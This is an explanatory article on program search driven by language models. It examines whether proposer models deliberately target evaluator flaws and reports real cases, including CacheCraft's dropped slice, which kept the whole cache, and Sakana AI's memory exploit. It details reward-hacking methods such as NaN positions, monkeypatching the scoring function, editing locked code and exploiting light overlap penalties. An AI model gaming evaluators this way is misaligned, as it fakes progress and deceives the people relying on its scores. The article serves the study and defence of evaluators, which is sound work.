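# Can a proposer model that reads an evaluator's code target its flaws?

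## How does a search driven by a language model work, and what can the model see?

Program search driven by a language model looks for computer programs that do well on a task a machine can grade. A language model, the proposer, writes or edits candidate programs. The evaluator, which is ordinary code, runs each candidate and returns a score. The software around them, the harness, assembles the prompts, controls access to files, executes the candidates and stores the results. Google DeepMind built an early system of this type, FunSearch, in 2023. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor, which found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex-valued matrices with 48 scalar multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs.

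Such searches sometimes return a program that scores well only because the evaluator has a flaw. A proposer with the evaluator's code in its prompt could target the flaw. It could also exploit the flaw by accident, and the search would still keep the program because it keeps whatever scores well. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what information the proposer receives, which differs considerably between harnesses.

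### One turn of the loop

Many groups test their systems on the same small geometry problem, which Sharma describes in *OpenEvolve*, a set of slides on an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve. The system must place exactly 26 circles in a unit square, with no circle overlapping another or crossing the edge, and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum from 2.6340 to 2.6358. Honest gains are now tiny, and the record has since risen only to 2.635983085, a figure that *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) takes from Packomania, an online table of the best known packings.

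The user starts the search with a seed program, an evaluator and a description of the problem. In Google Cloud's tutorial for its commercial version of AlphaEvolve, the seed puts one circle in the centre, eight in an inner ring and sixteen in an outer ring, and leaves a 26th near a corner. The seed goes into the archive, the stored population of scored programs, and the loop begins.

First the harness draws a parent from the archive, usually with a preference for high scores. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports the official settings of OpenEvolve, which the paper's own system, Vesper, also uses. The archive consists of five "islands", separate populations that pass copies of their best programs to a neighbour after every 50 candidates. The parent comes from the top 20 percent by score with probability 0.7,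 and otherwise from the rest. An island holds at most five programs, so if the harness ranks each island separately, the top 20 percent is a single program, which becomes the parent of about 70 percent of the island's new candidates. Under such a rule, a program with an inflated score can quickly take over an island.

Next the harness builds the prompt. In AlphaEvolve, the prompt contains several earlier programs from the archive and instructions on how to propose changes. It usually also includes the results of running an earlier program and its score. Users can add equations, code snippets or literature.

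The proposer then edits the parent. In AlphaEvolve, it writes search-and-replace blocks, each with a passage of existing code and its replacement, and comment markers in the file show which regions it can change. For circle packing, an edit might replace the rings with a numerical optimiser that pushes the circles apart and lets them grow. In Vesper, the proposer is a coding agent, a language model that can open files, run code and correct its own errors before it submits anything. It has up to an hour for this step.

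The evaluator then runs the candidate. In Google Cloud's tutorial, it scores a valid packing by the sum of its radii and gives an invalid one minus infinity, with a short explanation of what went wrong. A candidate can also be a program that searches for good constructions. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and mostly evolved programs of this kind. Each program had a time limit (100 seconds, for example), started from the best construction so far, and received the score of the best object it found. One reply from the proposer can therefore start a low-compute search through millions of constructions. That search may run into a gap in the evaluator's checks even if nothing in the proposer's text alluded to one.

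Finally, the harness stores the program with its score, and the cycle starts again. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve typically uses thousands of model samples and FunSearch millions.

### Where score and task come apart

The evaluator gives each candidate *c* a score *h*(*c*), and *v*(*c*) is how well *c* does the job the designers had in mind. The harness can compute *h*, but nobody has code for *v*, or they would have used it as the evaluator. An evaluator flaw is a region of possible programs where *h* goes up and *v* does not. An exploit is a candidate *c*′ that uses such a flaw to score higher than its parent *c* without doing the job better, so that *h*(*c*′) > *h*(*c*) while *v*(*c*′) ≤ *v*(*c*).

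Reward hacking is the general name for gaining score through exploits. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers call the score a reward. Ishibashi and colleagues use "evaluation hacking" and Georgiev and colleagues use "cheating phenomenon" to mean much the same thing. An exploit counts as one whether or not the proposer planned it.

The simplest flaw is a missing check. An evaluator that tests whether the circles stay inside the square, but not whether they overlap, would accept 26 circles of radius 0.5 on top of one another and award 13 points. A subtler flaw can occur in the interface between the candidate program and the evaluator. The seed program in Google Cloud's tutorial returns its own sum of radii along with the coordinates. An evaluator that used this sum as the score, instead of adding up the radii itself, would award any number the candidate returned.

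An output check, a rule that a candidate's output must satisfy before it receives any score, can close some gaps of this kind. For example, 26 disjoint circles inside a unit square cover an area of at most 1, so π∑*r*² ≤ 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (∑*r*)² ≤ 26∑*r*² ≤ 26/π, so the sum of radii cannot exceed about 2.877. Ishibashi and colleagues had some runs that reported sums above 10¹⁰, and they discarded everything above 3 in the runs that had no other filter. Such a bound does not catch a packing with slight overlaps and a sum of 2.7.

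An evaluator may also check for a violation but penalize it too lightly. Suppose it subtracts *w* times the depth of any overlap from the sum of radii. Two touching circles that each grow by ε add 2ε to the sum and lose 2*w*ε, so the overlap raises the score when *w* is below 1. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* lists this risk and recommends a much heavier penalty. Google Cloud's advice varies, however. Its *Quantify the optimization target* recommends correctness as a hard gate, with a failure score for any wrong candidate, and calls the gate the primary defence against gaming. Its *Evaluator implementation patterns* prefers soft penalties even for hard constraints, because a nearly valid candidate then scores better than a hopeless one and the search can improve gradually. Soft penalties give the search this smoother signal but also create a new place for exploits.

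Another flaw is thin test coverage, where the evaluator has a check but applies it to too few cases. Georgiev and colleagues encountered this when a condition had to hold everywhere but their evaluator approximated it at separate points. For example, if a function must never be negative and the evaluator samples it on a grid, a candidate can return a function that dips below zero between the grid points. A second exercise in Google Cloud's tutorial has the same weakness. The candidate plans a short tour through 50 cities, and its score is an average over five fixed maps. A program that stored a good tour for each of those maps would score very well but be useless on a sixth.

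The remaining kind is scoring code that the candidate can influence. If the evaluator runs the candidate inside its own Python process, the candidate may be able to replace the function that adds up the radii before the evaluator calls it. The markers around the editable block protect the text of the rest of the file, but they don't restrict what the edited code does when it runs. Google Cloud's tutorial presents the frozen part of the file as the assurance that the proposer cannot change how a candidate scores, but Google Cloud also advises users to check that everything outside the editable block is unchanged and to scan each candidate for Python facilities that let code reach beyond its own function (`sys`, `os`, `inspect`, `eval`, `exec`, `getattr`, `setattr`).

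The number of such gaps that remain depends on how much work goes into the evaluator, and reports of this effort vary widely. Georgiev and colleagues took a few hours at most, on average, to set up each problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve users, describes subject experts who spent many months uncovering hidden constraints before the search gave them valid solutions.

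### What reaches the proposer

Most harnesses give the proposer a description of the task in plain language. Beyond that, its access to the evaluator can include any of the following:

- The score only. The proposer receives a number for each earlier program, perhaps 2.41 for one packing and minus infinity for another.
- The score with error messages and logs, such as a line reporting that circles 3 and 17 overlap.
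- The test cases. Circle packing has just one, *n* = 26, and the task description already contains it. In the tour problem the test cases are the five maps, and they are worth a great deal to a program that stores answers.
- The evaluator's source. The proposer can read how the overlap test works, what numerical tolerance it allows and which tests are absent.
- Permission to run the evaluator, which lets the proposer try several variants and submit the one that scores best.
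- Permission to change files around the evaluator, up to the scoring code itself.

These kinds of access are not strictly cumulative. A harness could let an agent run an evaluator whose code it cannot read, or show the code to a model that cannot run anything.

| System | What the proposer receives | Evaluator's source | Run or change the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch (2023) | Earlier solutions only | Not included | Neither |
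| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Earlier programs, scores, results of execution, optional context | Not stated | Neither |
| AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud | Task description, editable block, scores, text feedback | Depends on a setting and on where the user puts the scoring code | Neither |
| OpenEvolve | Earlier programs, scores, error feedback | Not among the stated contents of the prompt | Neither |
| Vesper (2026) | A repository and a database of past trials | Yes | Can run it; can write to any file in its workspace |

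FunSearch shows its model the least. Novikov and colleagues describe its prompts as minimal context, "only previous solutions". Those solutions still carry some information about the evaluator, because FunSearch selected them for their high scores. A capable model could infer part of the scoring rule from what they have in common.

It is unclear whether the model in the original AlphaEvolve saw the evaluator's source code. In the example that Novikov and colleagues print, the user's file contains the `evaluate` function below the editable blocks. The prompt quotes programs from that file with some lines replaced by dots, and the missing lines may include the function. A user could in any case paste it in as extra context.

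The commercial version is better documented. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the prompt includes only the editable block by default. A setting adds the fixed code around it, and Google Cloud highly recommends that setting for complex structural reasoning. If a user follows this advice and keeps the scoring function in the same file, the proposer can see the evaluator's source, perhaps without the user noticing. Google Cloud's remedy, given on its page about reward hacking, is to put the scoring logic in a separate file that the model cannot see. The evaluator runs on the user's side, and the service receives scores and up to about ten short texts per candidate.

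The user also decides what those texts contain. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes adding raw logs and failure details to later prompts so that the model can learn from its errors. The page on evaluator patterns, however, treats the logs of programs that fail the first safety tests as material for people to analyze later, not as a signal for the search. Finding out what the proposer saw in a particular run therefore requires looking at that run's prompts.

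OpenEvolve's proposer answers each prompt with a single reply and has no access to the codebase. In the configuration that Ishibashi and colleagues ran, the prompt included the three best programs and two more for diversity. OpenEvolve's package page also lists an "artifact side-channel" for error feedback. Neither description mentions the evaluator's source. But the user controls the task prompt here too, and researchers sometimes put checking code into it, so a system's name is a poor guide to what its proposer could read. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) prints a prompt for the 26 circles that contains the whole function for testing overlap and boundaries, copied from AlphaEvolve's validation script. Every method in that comparison received it.

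Vesper gives its agents broad access. Its archive starts from one repository branch that contains both the algorithm and the evaluation code. Each agent works in its own copy, where it can read source files, run evaluations, inspect errors and use its workspace's file system without restriction. It can also query the database of past trials, including those from other islands. Ishibashi and colleagues regard reward hacking as an acute risk when agents can inspect and modify the evaluation code, and they have a second agent review each candidate. They do not specify whether the official score comes from the agent's copy of the evaluator or from a clean one. If it comes from the agent's copy, an agent could raise its score by editing the evaluator without changing the packing.

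The proposer and the candidate can also have different access. A harness may keep the evaluator's source out of every prompt but run the candidate in a directory where it can open the evaluator's file. The candidate could then print the file to its error output, and if the harness forwards that output, the source would appear in the next prompt.

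## What separates targeting a flaw from stumbling on one?

Targeting a flaw means producing an exploit because of information about the evaluator, so that different information would have led to a different exploit or none. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar test to decide which systems count as agents. In the paper's example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. An exploit's code alone often doesn't show whether the proposer targeted the flaw or stumbled on it.

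### Blind mutators, planners and habits

A blind mutator changes programs in ways that do not depend on how the evaluator works. The clearest example is genetic programming, an older form of program search that edits programs at random, such as by swapping one variable for another. Let *p*(*e* | *I*) be the probability that a new candidate contains exploit *e* when the proposer has information *I* about the evaluator. For a blind mutator, *p*(*e* | *I*) is the same whatever *I* is. Selection alone can still make exploits common in such a search.

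A planner, by contrast, reads the evaluator, works out which program would score well without doing the job, and writes it. Its *p*(*e* | *I*) is high when *I* contains the flawed code and drops when someone repairs it.

A language model without access to the evaluator fits neither description well. It has learned from a lot of code how people usually write programs and tests. It may know that graders often reuse the same few test cases or fail to handle NaN, the "not a number" value that results from operations such as zero divided by zero. Any size comparison with NaN is false. So if a circle-packing evaluator rejects a candidate only when the distance between two circles' centres is less than the sum of their radii, it will accept circles of any size whose positions are NaN.

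All three kinds of proposer could produce this exploit. A random edit could introduce a division by zero into the optimiser. The optimiser would then lose the circles' positions, and its own overlap test would never stop the circles from growing. A model with good general knowledge could try NaN because it often works. A planner could read the evaluator's overlap test and notice this gap. The resulting programs might be almost identical, but only the planner would have targeted the flaw.

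Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of language models and random mutation in *Evolution through Large Models*. They planted up to five bugs in a short Python function that returns the parity of four bits (their sum, modulo two). Four of the bugs renamed variables, and the fifth changed the modulo from two to three. Each mutator had a single step to turn the broken function into one that passed the unit tests. The random mutator's success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with five bugs it failed in all 100,000 trials. A language model with 300 million parameters, trained on code changes from GitHub, could fix all five at once. Its success rate dropped only with the fifth bug, which differed in type from the others.

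The comparison helped the model by including the message "Fixed bugs" and a comment explaining what the function should return, neither of which the random mutator could use. Four of the bugs were also the same mistake, so one idea was enough to fix them. But the model made several coordinated changes that passed unit tests that were not in its input, because it had learned what such a function normally looks like. The same ability could produce a multi-part exploit for an evaluator whose code the model has never read.

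These habits also restrict what a model tries. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models mutate small programs for an agent in a grid world 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so selection played no part. In 87 percent of these chains, more than 93 percent of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Random mutation did not converge to a comparable degree. The programming language was tiny, and the percentages may be much lower in Python. If the tendency carries over, though, a language model will write some exploits far more often than random editing would and will almost never write others. A thousand candidates from such a model would also amount to fewer than a thousand independent attempts.

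### The odds of an accident

An example with an invented number of candidates helps show how much chance can explain. Suppose a run has *N* = 1,500 candidates, and each contains a certain exploit with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that at least one candidate contains the exploit is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Some flaws, like the division by zero above, can be exploited with a single edit. If 1 candidate in 2,000 makes that edit, the exploit turns up in about 53 percent of runs. Chance is enough to explain an exploit that common, so finding it in a run is very weak evidence that the proposer targeted it.

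Other exploits need several edits at once. Suppose a candidate can raise its score by replacing the evaluator's function for adding up the radii. It has to import the right module, use the function's exact name, and supply a replacement that returns its result in the right format. Completing only two of these steps earns nothing. If each step has an independent 1 in 100 chance, all three occur together in 1 candidate in a million, and the exploit turns up in about 0.15 percent of runs. A proposer that reads the evaluator can get the module, the name and the format from the code. If it writes the exploit in 1 candidate out of 20 and makes honest attempts in the other 19, the exploit appears after about 20 candidates on average.

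This argument's weak point is its assumption that the parts of the exploit appear independently. Software testers often replace a function while a program is running, a technique called monkeypatching. A language model that has written the first step of a familiar technique is likely to write the rest. If the first step has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing and each of the other two then follows half the time, 1 candidate in 400 contains the whole exploit, and it appears in about 98 percent of runs. The model would still have to guess the names, but `evaluate` is not hard to guess. A three-part exploit is therefore strong evidence that the model wasn't editing at random, but much weaker evidence that it wasn't just reproducing a familiar technique.

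### How selection can assemble an exploit

The one-in-a-million figure also assumes that the first two edits don't raise the score. Suppose instead that each edit raises it a little by itself, and that the search always edits its best program. The first useful edit can be any of the three, so finding it takes about 33 candidates. The second can be either of the remaining two and takes about 50, and the last takes about 100. The search then needs around 183 candidates instead of a million to find the whole exploit, and no step requires foresight. Too light a penalty for overlapping circles gives this kind of partial credit. Each slightly deeper overlap scores slightly higher, so a search can move step by step from a legal packing to an absurd one.

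The same effect appears in fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to try to make it crash. *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) describes a bug that occurs only when the input equals a particular four-byte number. A random guess is right about once in 4.3 billion attempts. If the fuzzer receives a signal after each correct byte, it needs about 256 guesses per byte, or roughly 1,000 in total. *FairFuzz* (2017) describes a real program that gave a fuzzer such a signal because it happened to compare long strings one byte at a time, whereas a single comparison of the whole string would have given none. *Improving AFL++ CmpLog* (2022) explains that other tools analyze the program's code and compute the required bytes directly, so they don't need lucky guesses or a signal after each correct byte.

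Rewarding simpler steps can make random mutation much more likely to produce a complex function. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues let small self-copying programs mutate at random and compete for computing time. Programs earned extra time by performing logic functions on strings of bits. The hardest function, EQU, needed many instructions to work together. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when eight simpler functions also earned time, but in none of 50 when only EQU did, even though those populations tried more variants on average (about 21.5 million against 12.2 million).

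The programs that first performed EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations. But in the lineage that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, the first such program depended on 35 instructions, most of which had evolved earlier. Someone who saw only the last edit would badly underestimate how much had to come together, and might think chance could never have built the program if they saw only the finished version. Some lineages went through a harmful mutation that later proved necessary. Program search with a language model also allows such detours when the harness draws some parents from outside the top scorers.

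In the main experiment of Lehman and colleagues, a language model edited programs that built two-dimensional walking robots from masses and springs, and a simulator scored each robot by how far it travelled. The model received vague instructions, such as "Small change to make_walker function", that didn't mention the simulator. Each run evaluated about a million programs. Some of the runs produced robots that scored well by exploiting chaotic motion, which depended too heavily on the exact starting conditions. One group of these robots later proved a poor starting point for robots on other terrains. The model had no description of this weakness, so most likely some of its edits produced chaotic robots and selection kept the ones that went far.

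### Signs of targeting

If a proposer targets flaws, its exploits should differ from those found by chance in when they appear, what they look like and how they respond to changes. These differences give four signs of targeting, though each could have other causes.

An exploit may be evidence of targeting if its parts raise the score only when combined. If the exploit's ancestors in the archive already had some of its parts and gained score from them, selection could have assembled it gradually. If all the parts arrived in one edit and none raises the score alone, gradual selection can't explain the exploit, and independent random edits are very unlikely to have produced it. The proposer could still have recalled a memorized technique. The archive may also omit intermediate steps. A coding agent that can run the evaluator might try fifty versions before it submits one, and a candidate that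 is itself a search program can try millions of constructions in one evaluation. In both cases, trial and error could produce an exploit that appears in the archive as a single edit.

How early an exploit appears also helps distinguish targeting from accident. If each candidate has a 1 in 2,000 chance of exploiting the flaw by accident, an exploit appears among the first 20 candidates in about 1 percent of runs. With the reader's chance of 1 in 20, one appears that early in about 64 percent. An early exploit is therefore much more likely from the reader, provided that accidents are as rare as 1 in 2,000. They can be far more common. For example, if the evaluator doesn't check for overlaps, an optimiser with an ordinary bug can score too high on its first attempt. Published examples can also mislead, because someone who searches 100 runs for early exploits has about a 63 percent chance of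 finding at least one even if all of them are accidents.

A proposer could also know the exploit from its training. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, tested how well a model from their company, Anthropic, finds security flaws. They focused on previously unknown flaws, partly because a model that reproduces a known one may simply remember it. The evaluators for popular problems such as circle packing are public, so a proposer may likewise remember a flaw rather than find it by reading the code. A model that uses a remembered flaw in the particular evaluator it faces is targeting that flaw, but removing the source code from its prompt would not stop it.

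The sign closest to the definition of targeting is that exploits change when the evaluator's code changes. This test can mislead if researchers repair one flaw, introduce another and run the whole search again. The new run will probably find different exploits even with a blind mutator, because different programs now score well. Kenton and colleagues describe the same problem with a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. The thermostat therefore adapts only when its design process is counted as part of the system. Similarly, in program search, the archive and its selection rule adapt to a new evaluator whether or not the proposer does.

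A better test is to compare single replies from the proposer before any new scores come back. Researchers change only the evaluator source in the prompt and keep the parent program, the task description and the earlier scores the same. They could also show the proposer a flaw that the real evaluator does not have. If the replies target that flaw, selection cannot be the reason, because targeting it does not raise a program's score.

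A positive result from this test would show that the source code influenced the exploit, but not that the model understood the exploit was something the designers didn't want. A proposer that reads a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ in the overlap test and lets the circles overlap by that much may be treating the tolerance as part of the task. A negative result is also hard to interpret, since the model may have missed the particular flaw the researchers chose, or may have inferred the evaluator's behaviour from the scores.

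Finally, a proposer may name the flaw in its written reasoning before it makes the edit, for example by noting that the evaluator never compares the reported sum with the actual radii. This is evidence of targeting, because a proposer that stumbles on a flaw rarely describes it beforehand. But the written reasoning may not be what produced the edit, and a model that comments on possible gaps in every evaluator will sometimes be right by luck. The proposer could also mention a gap as something to avoid, while its edit exploits an unrelated bug. If no text names the flaw, the exploit may still be deliberate, because a model can use a flaw without writing about it, and many harnesses store only the final program.

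Each of these signs can appear without the others. An exploit that has several parts, appears within the first few candidates and disappears when the source changes would be very hard to explain without targeting, even if the model wrote nothing about it. A single-edit exploit that appears after a thousand candidates, even in a harness that shows the proposer everything, is weak evidence either way.

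### Why the difference matters for defence

The table uses the invented probabilities above to compare short, medium and very long searches. FunSearch, with its millions of model samples, would belong in the last column.

| How the exploit arises | Chance per candidate | 100 candidates | 1,500 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three random edits, no partial credit | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.15% | 63% |
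| One random edit | 1 in 2,000 | 5% | 53% | Almost 100% |
| Familiar technique, evaluator not visible | 1 in 400 | 22% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| Proposer reads the flaw in the code | 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The rarer an exploit is among candidates, the less likely a search is to find it by accident, but the risk grows with the number of candidates. To keep the chance of an accidental exploit below 5 percent in a run of 1,500 candidates, its probability per candidate must be below about 1 in 29,000. For a million candidates, it must be below about 1 in 19 million. A designer can reduce the risk by shortening the search or by removing the partial credit that leads towards an exploit. An evaluator that was safe enough for one search may need another review before a search that runs a thousand times as long.

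Random search also becomes less productive as the common flaws disappear. Böhme and Falk found in *Fuzzing* that twice as many machines find the same known bugs in half the time, but that finding each additional bug within a fixed time might require doubling the machines again. If program search with a blind mutator behaves similarly, repairing the flaws that turn up most often helps a lot, and the remaining ones will take much more computing to find.

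These calculations are little reassurance against a proposer that reads the code. If a single random edit can trigger the flaw, cutting the run from 1,500 candidates to 100 lowers the chance of hitting it by accident from 53 to 5 percent, but the code-reading proposer still finds its exploit 99 percent of the time. The risk from such a proposer depends much more on how hard the flaw is to recognise in the source than on how rarely random edits trigger it.

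Carlini and colleagues report a case of this in ordinary software. FFmpeg, a widely used video library, had a flaw that takes effect only when a frame consists of 65,536 pieces, while normal video uses a handful. FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world, yet every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the flaw since 2010. Anthropic's model found it while working with the source code, though it could also run the program and had been told to look for a vulnerability. A proposer is normally told to improve a score, and it may never look for a flaw it could find. But a designer who shows a capable proposer the evaluator's code can't reliably estimate how often it will look, and should assume that it will find even an obscure flaw.

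Some exploits fall between targeting a flaw and stumbling on one, because the model writes them from habit. A proposer may try NaN values, stored answers to fixed test cases, or replaced functions without having seen a line of the evaluator. Withholding the source removes the advantage of reading it but has no effect on these exploits. The most useful precaution against them is to test the evaluator with these tricks before the search begins.

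## Do these searches find evaluator flaws without reading the evaluator?

These searches do find evaluator flaws without reading the evaluator, and they did so before anyone used a language model as the proposer. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. Many of the anecdotes describe exploits of evaluator flaws, even though random mutation cannot read an evaluator.

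GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs, mutates a program's code and favours the versions that pass the most tests. In one trial, it had to repair a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another trial, candidate programs scored well if their output matched the correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test function then gave perfect scores to that candidate and others.

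Some exploits in the collection would look like targeting if a language model had written them. In 1997, Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied forces so large that the simulator's numbers overflowed to zero, and the simulator treated zero force as a perfectly gentle landing. An exploit can therefore appear early simply because the flaw is easy to hit.

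Krcah's experiments show that a search can also find a new flaw after the evaluator changes, without reading either version of the code. He wanted creatures that jump, and first scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some became long poles with a heavy top, which toppled over and swung their foot into the air.

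In Ofria's experiment, random mutation produced behaviour resembling deception. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's fixed inputs and stop replicating during the test. After he randomised the inputs, they only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up replication, so some passed the test and then replicated faster outside it.

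Lehman, Clune and colleagues explain that a loophole is often simpler to reach than the intended solution. For example, a body needs only height to fall over, not the coordinated limbs that walking requires. Their collection can't show how often exploits occur, because they picked the best stories from 90 submissions. It also can't show what a language model does, because the model's edits are far from random. A better test is a search where a language model had no access to the evaluator's code and an exploit won anyway.

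### A missing slice in CacheCraft

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search. Its system, CacheCraft, uses OpenEvolve to look for ways to save memory when a language model reads a long prompt. For every token (a word or part of a word), the model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, in the KV cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy decides which tokens' entries to discard before the model starts its answer.

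Each candidate is a short Python file with two functions. `score_tokens` rates each token's importance, and `select_tokens_to_keep` returns the positions of the tokens to keep. In the final tests, a policy had to discard 88 percent of the cache, so it could keep only 491 tokens of a 4,096-token prompt. The evaluator applied the policy to an eight-billion-parameter model and scored the model's answers on RULER, a benchmark of 13 tasks such as finding planted facts in a long text. To save time during the search, the evaluator first tested each candidate on 2 percent of RULER and used a larger sample only for candidates that scored at least 45.

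The designers wanted good answers from a small cache. The evaluator measured answer quality but relied on the candidate to keep the cache small.

Poudel and colleagues tested whether a search starting from a policy with a weak scoring rule could reach a rule like that of FRC, their best policy, which scores 84.6. They ran four searches of 500 iterations each, with one new candidate per iteration, and varied settings such as the number of islands and the randomness of the model's replies. Two of the searches produced policies with a reported score of 95.6. The model scores 95.7 with no compression, so they became suspicious, checked which tokens the two policies kept, and found that both kept every token.

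The original selection function ended with this line:

`return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`

`k` is the number of tokens the policy may keep. The NumPy function `argpartition` reorders the positions so that the `k` highest-scoring ones come last, and the slice `[-k:]` then takes only those. Both evolved programs left out the slice, so they returned every position in a different order and the harness discarded nothing.

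With the slice restored, one program scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. ChunkKV, an existing policy, scores 69.2. One program rated tokens much better than the other, but their scores had been identical because the ratings no longer affected which tokens stayed. An exploit like this also stops useful progress among its descendants, because their score is already at the level of an uncompressed cache and improving `score_tokens` can't raise it.

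### The same exploit in locked code

A longer search of 1,500 iterations ran into the same flaw in a different way. For this search, Poudel and colleagues had narrowed the editable part of the file to the scoring rule. The selection function was outside the markers for that part, and the file included a comment stating this. The proposer was a version of Qwen3.5 with roughly 32 billion parameters and reasoning mode turned off.

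At iteration 1,073, the best program did not exploit a flaw in the evaluator. It combined the same three measures of attention as FRC, with different weights, and scored 90.7 on the larger sample, within about half a point of FRC at the compression level used in the search. At iteration 1,264, it was displaced by a program that scored 95.6 and whose selection function, which nobody was supposed to edit, had lost its slice. The search did not keep the earlier program, and the paper reports it as the run's result only because its authors looked back past the final winner.

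The exploit needed a gap in the evaluator, which never compared the number of returned positions with `k`. In the longer search, it also needed a gap in the harness, which accepted edits anywhere in the file. OpenEvolve's patching function looked for the passage that the proposer wanted to replace but didn't check whether that passage lay between the markers, so the markers served only as documentation.

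The paper is inconsistent about how clearly the proposer was told about this limit. One appendix describes an instruction to modify the marked region, while another says OpenEvolve's default prompt never mentions the markers. The appendices also disagree about the length check. One lists it among the rules for the longer search, but a program that kept every token could not have scored 95.6 if the evaluator had enforced it.

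Poudel and colleagues added an output check to repair the evaluator. A policy that selects individual tokens must now return exactly `k` different, valid positions. The evaluator applies this rule at every stage. It treats a violation as invalid output rather than a low score, so a program that breaks the rule can't enter the archive.

The stated rule is weaker for policies that keep or discard tokens in blocks, as FRC does with blocks of 20. The kept positions must be distinct and valid, and every prompt in a batch must keep the same number of tokens, but the rule does not set that number. A block policy that kept the whole cache would apparently pass.

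The authors also propose changes to close this gap and the one in the harness. OpenEvolve would reject edits outside the markers, which would take about ten lines of code, and its prompt would state this limit in one sentence. The evaluator would check for outputs that cover the entire cache. A draft of the new rules includes the edit restriction and the coverage check, but none of the paper's results use the draft.

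### Could CacheCraft's proposer have aimed at the missing check?

According to the paper, each prompt described the role, the objective and the format for edits, then gave the complete parent program, three to five other programs from the archive, and an instruction to propose a change. The evaluator's source code is not on this list. The proposer also replied only once per prompt and could not run anything.

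The parent program contained `k` and the correct selection line, so the proposer could tell how many positions the function should return. Nothing in its code showed that the evaluator would accept more. A model could still guess that keeping everything would produce the best answers and that the evaluator might not check. The details of the case make such a guess unnecessary and fairly unlikely.

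The exploit is a single deletion, which a random edit to the program's syntax could produce. The same deletion appeared in three separate searches, which suggests it is a fairly common mistake for this model.

The timing is also consistent with a slip. Two of the four searches were affected, which suggests a chance of about 1 in 720 per candidate if every candidate is equally likely to lose the slice. At that rate, about 88 percent of searches with 1,500 candidates would contain the exploit. The only long search that finished did contain it, and the exploit took the lead after more than a thousand candidates. A proposer that exploited the missing check in 1 reply out of 20 would almost certainly have done so within its first hundred replies. Three exploits are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but they are enough to make frequent targeting implausible.

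The code also looks like a mistake. A program written to keep every token could return `np.arange(len(scores))`, which lists all the positions. The printed program already contained that line, for the case where `k` is at least the number of tokens. The exploit instead calculates `k` and partitions the scores, which is unnecessary if the aim is to keep them all.

Earlier in the long search, the same proposer had made another edit outside the markers, cutting a data structure from 22 fields to 5, with no reported gain in score. If a model edits locked code without any apparent benefit, it will occasionally make an edit that raises the score, and selection will keep that one.

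These searches used the model with reasoning turned off, so there is no written reasoning to show what the proposer intended. It could have reached this result without foreseeing the high score, because dropping a slice is an ordinary programming error. In most code the error would have caused a failure or a poor result, but this evaluator gave it the highest score in the archive.

Poudel and colleagues recommend reasoning models for future searches because they expect such models to respect limits that the software doesn't enforce. Their results offer little support for this expectation. They report no such exploit from their five earlier searches with reasoning turned on, but those searches had at most 500 candidates in total. At a rate of 1 exploit per 720 candidates, 500 candidates would contain no exploit about half the time.

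### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. It used language models to translate operations from PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, into CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. An evolutionary search then tried to make the kernels faster. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

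Outside users soon tested the kernels, and Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model* reports that one measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana then published a correction, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) reproduces. The company credited a reader known as main_horse and wrote that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code". The exploit let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

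Outside users explained that a faulty kernel could reuse memory that still held earlier results. If the evaluator computes the correct answer with PyTorch, releases the memory holding it, and then gives that memory to the kernel for its output, a kernel that writes nothing will leave the correct answer in place. It passes the check and runs extremely fast because it does no work.

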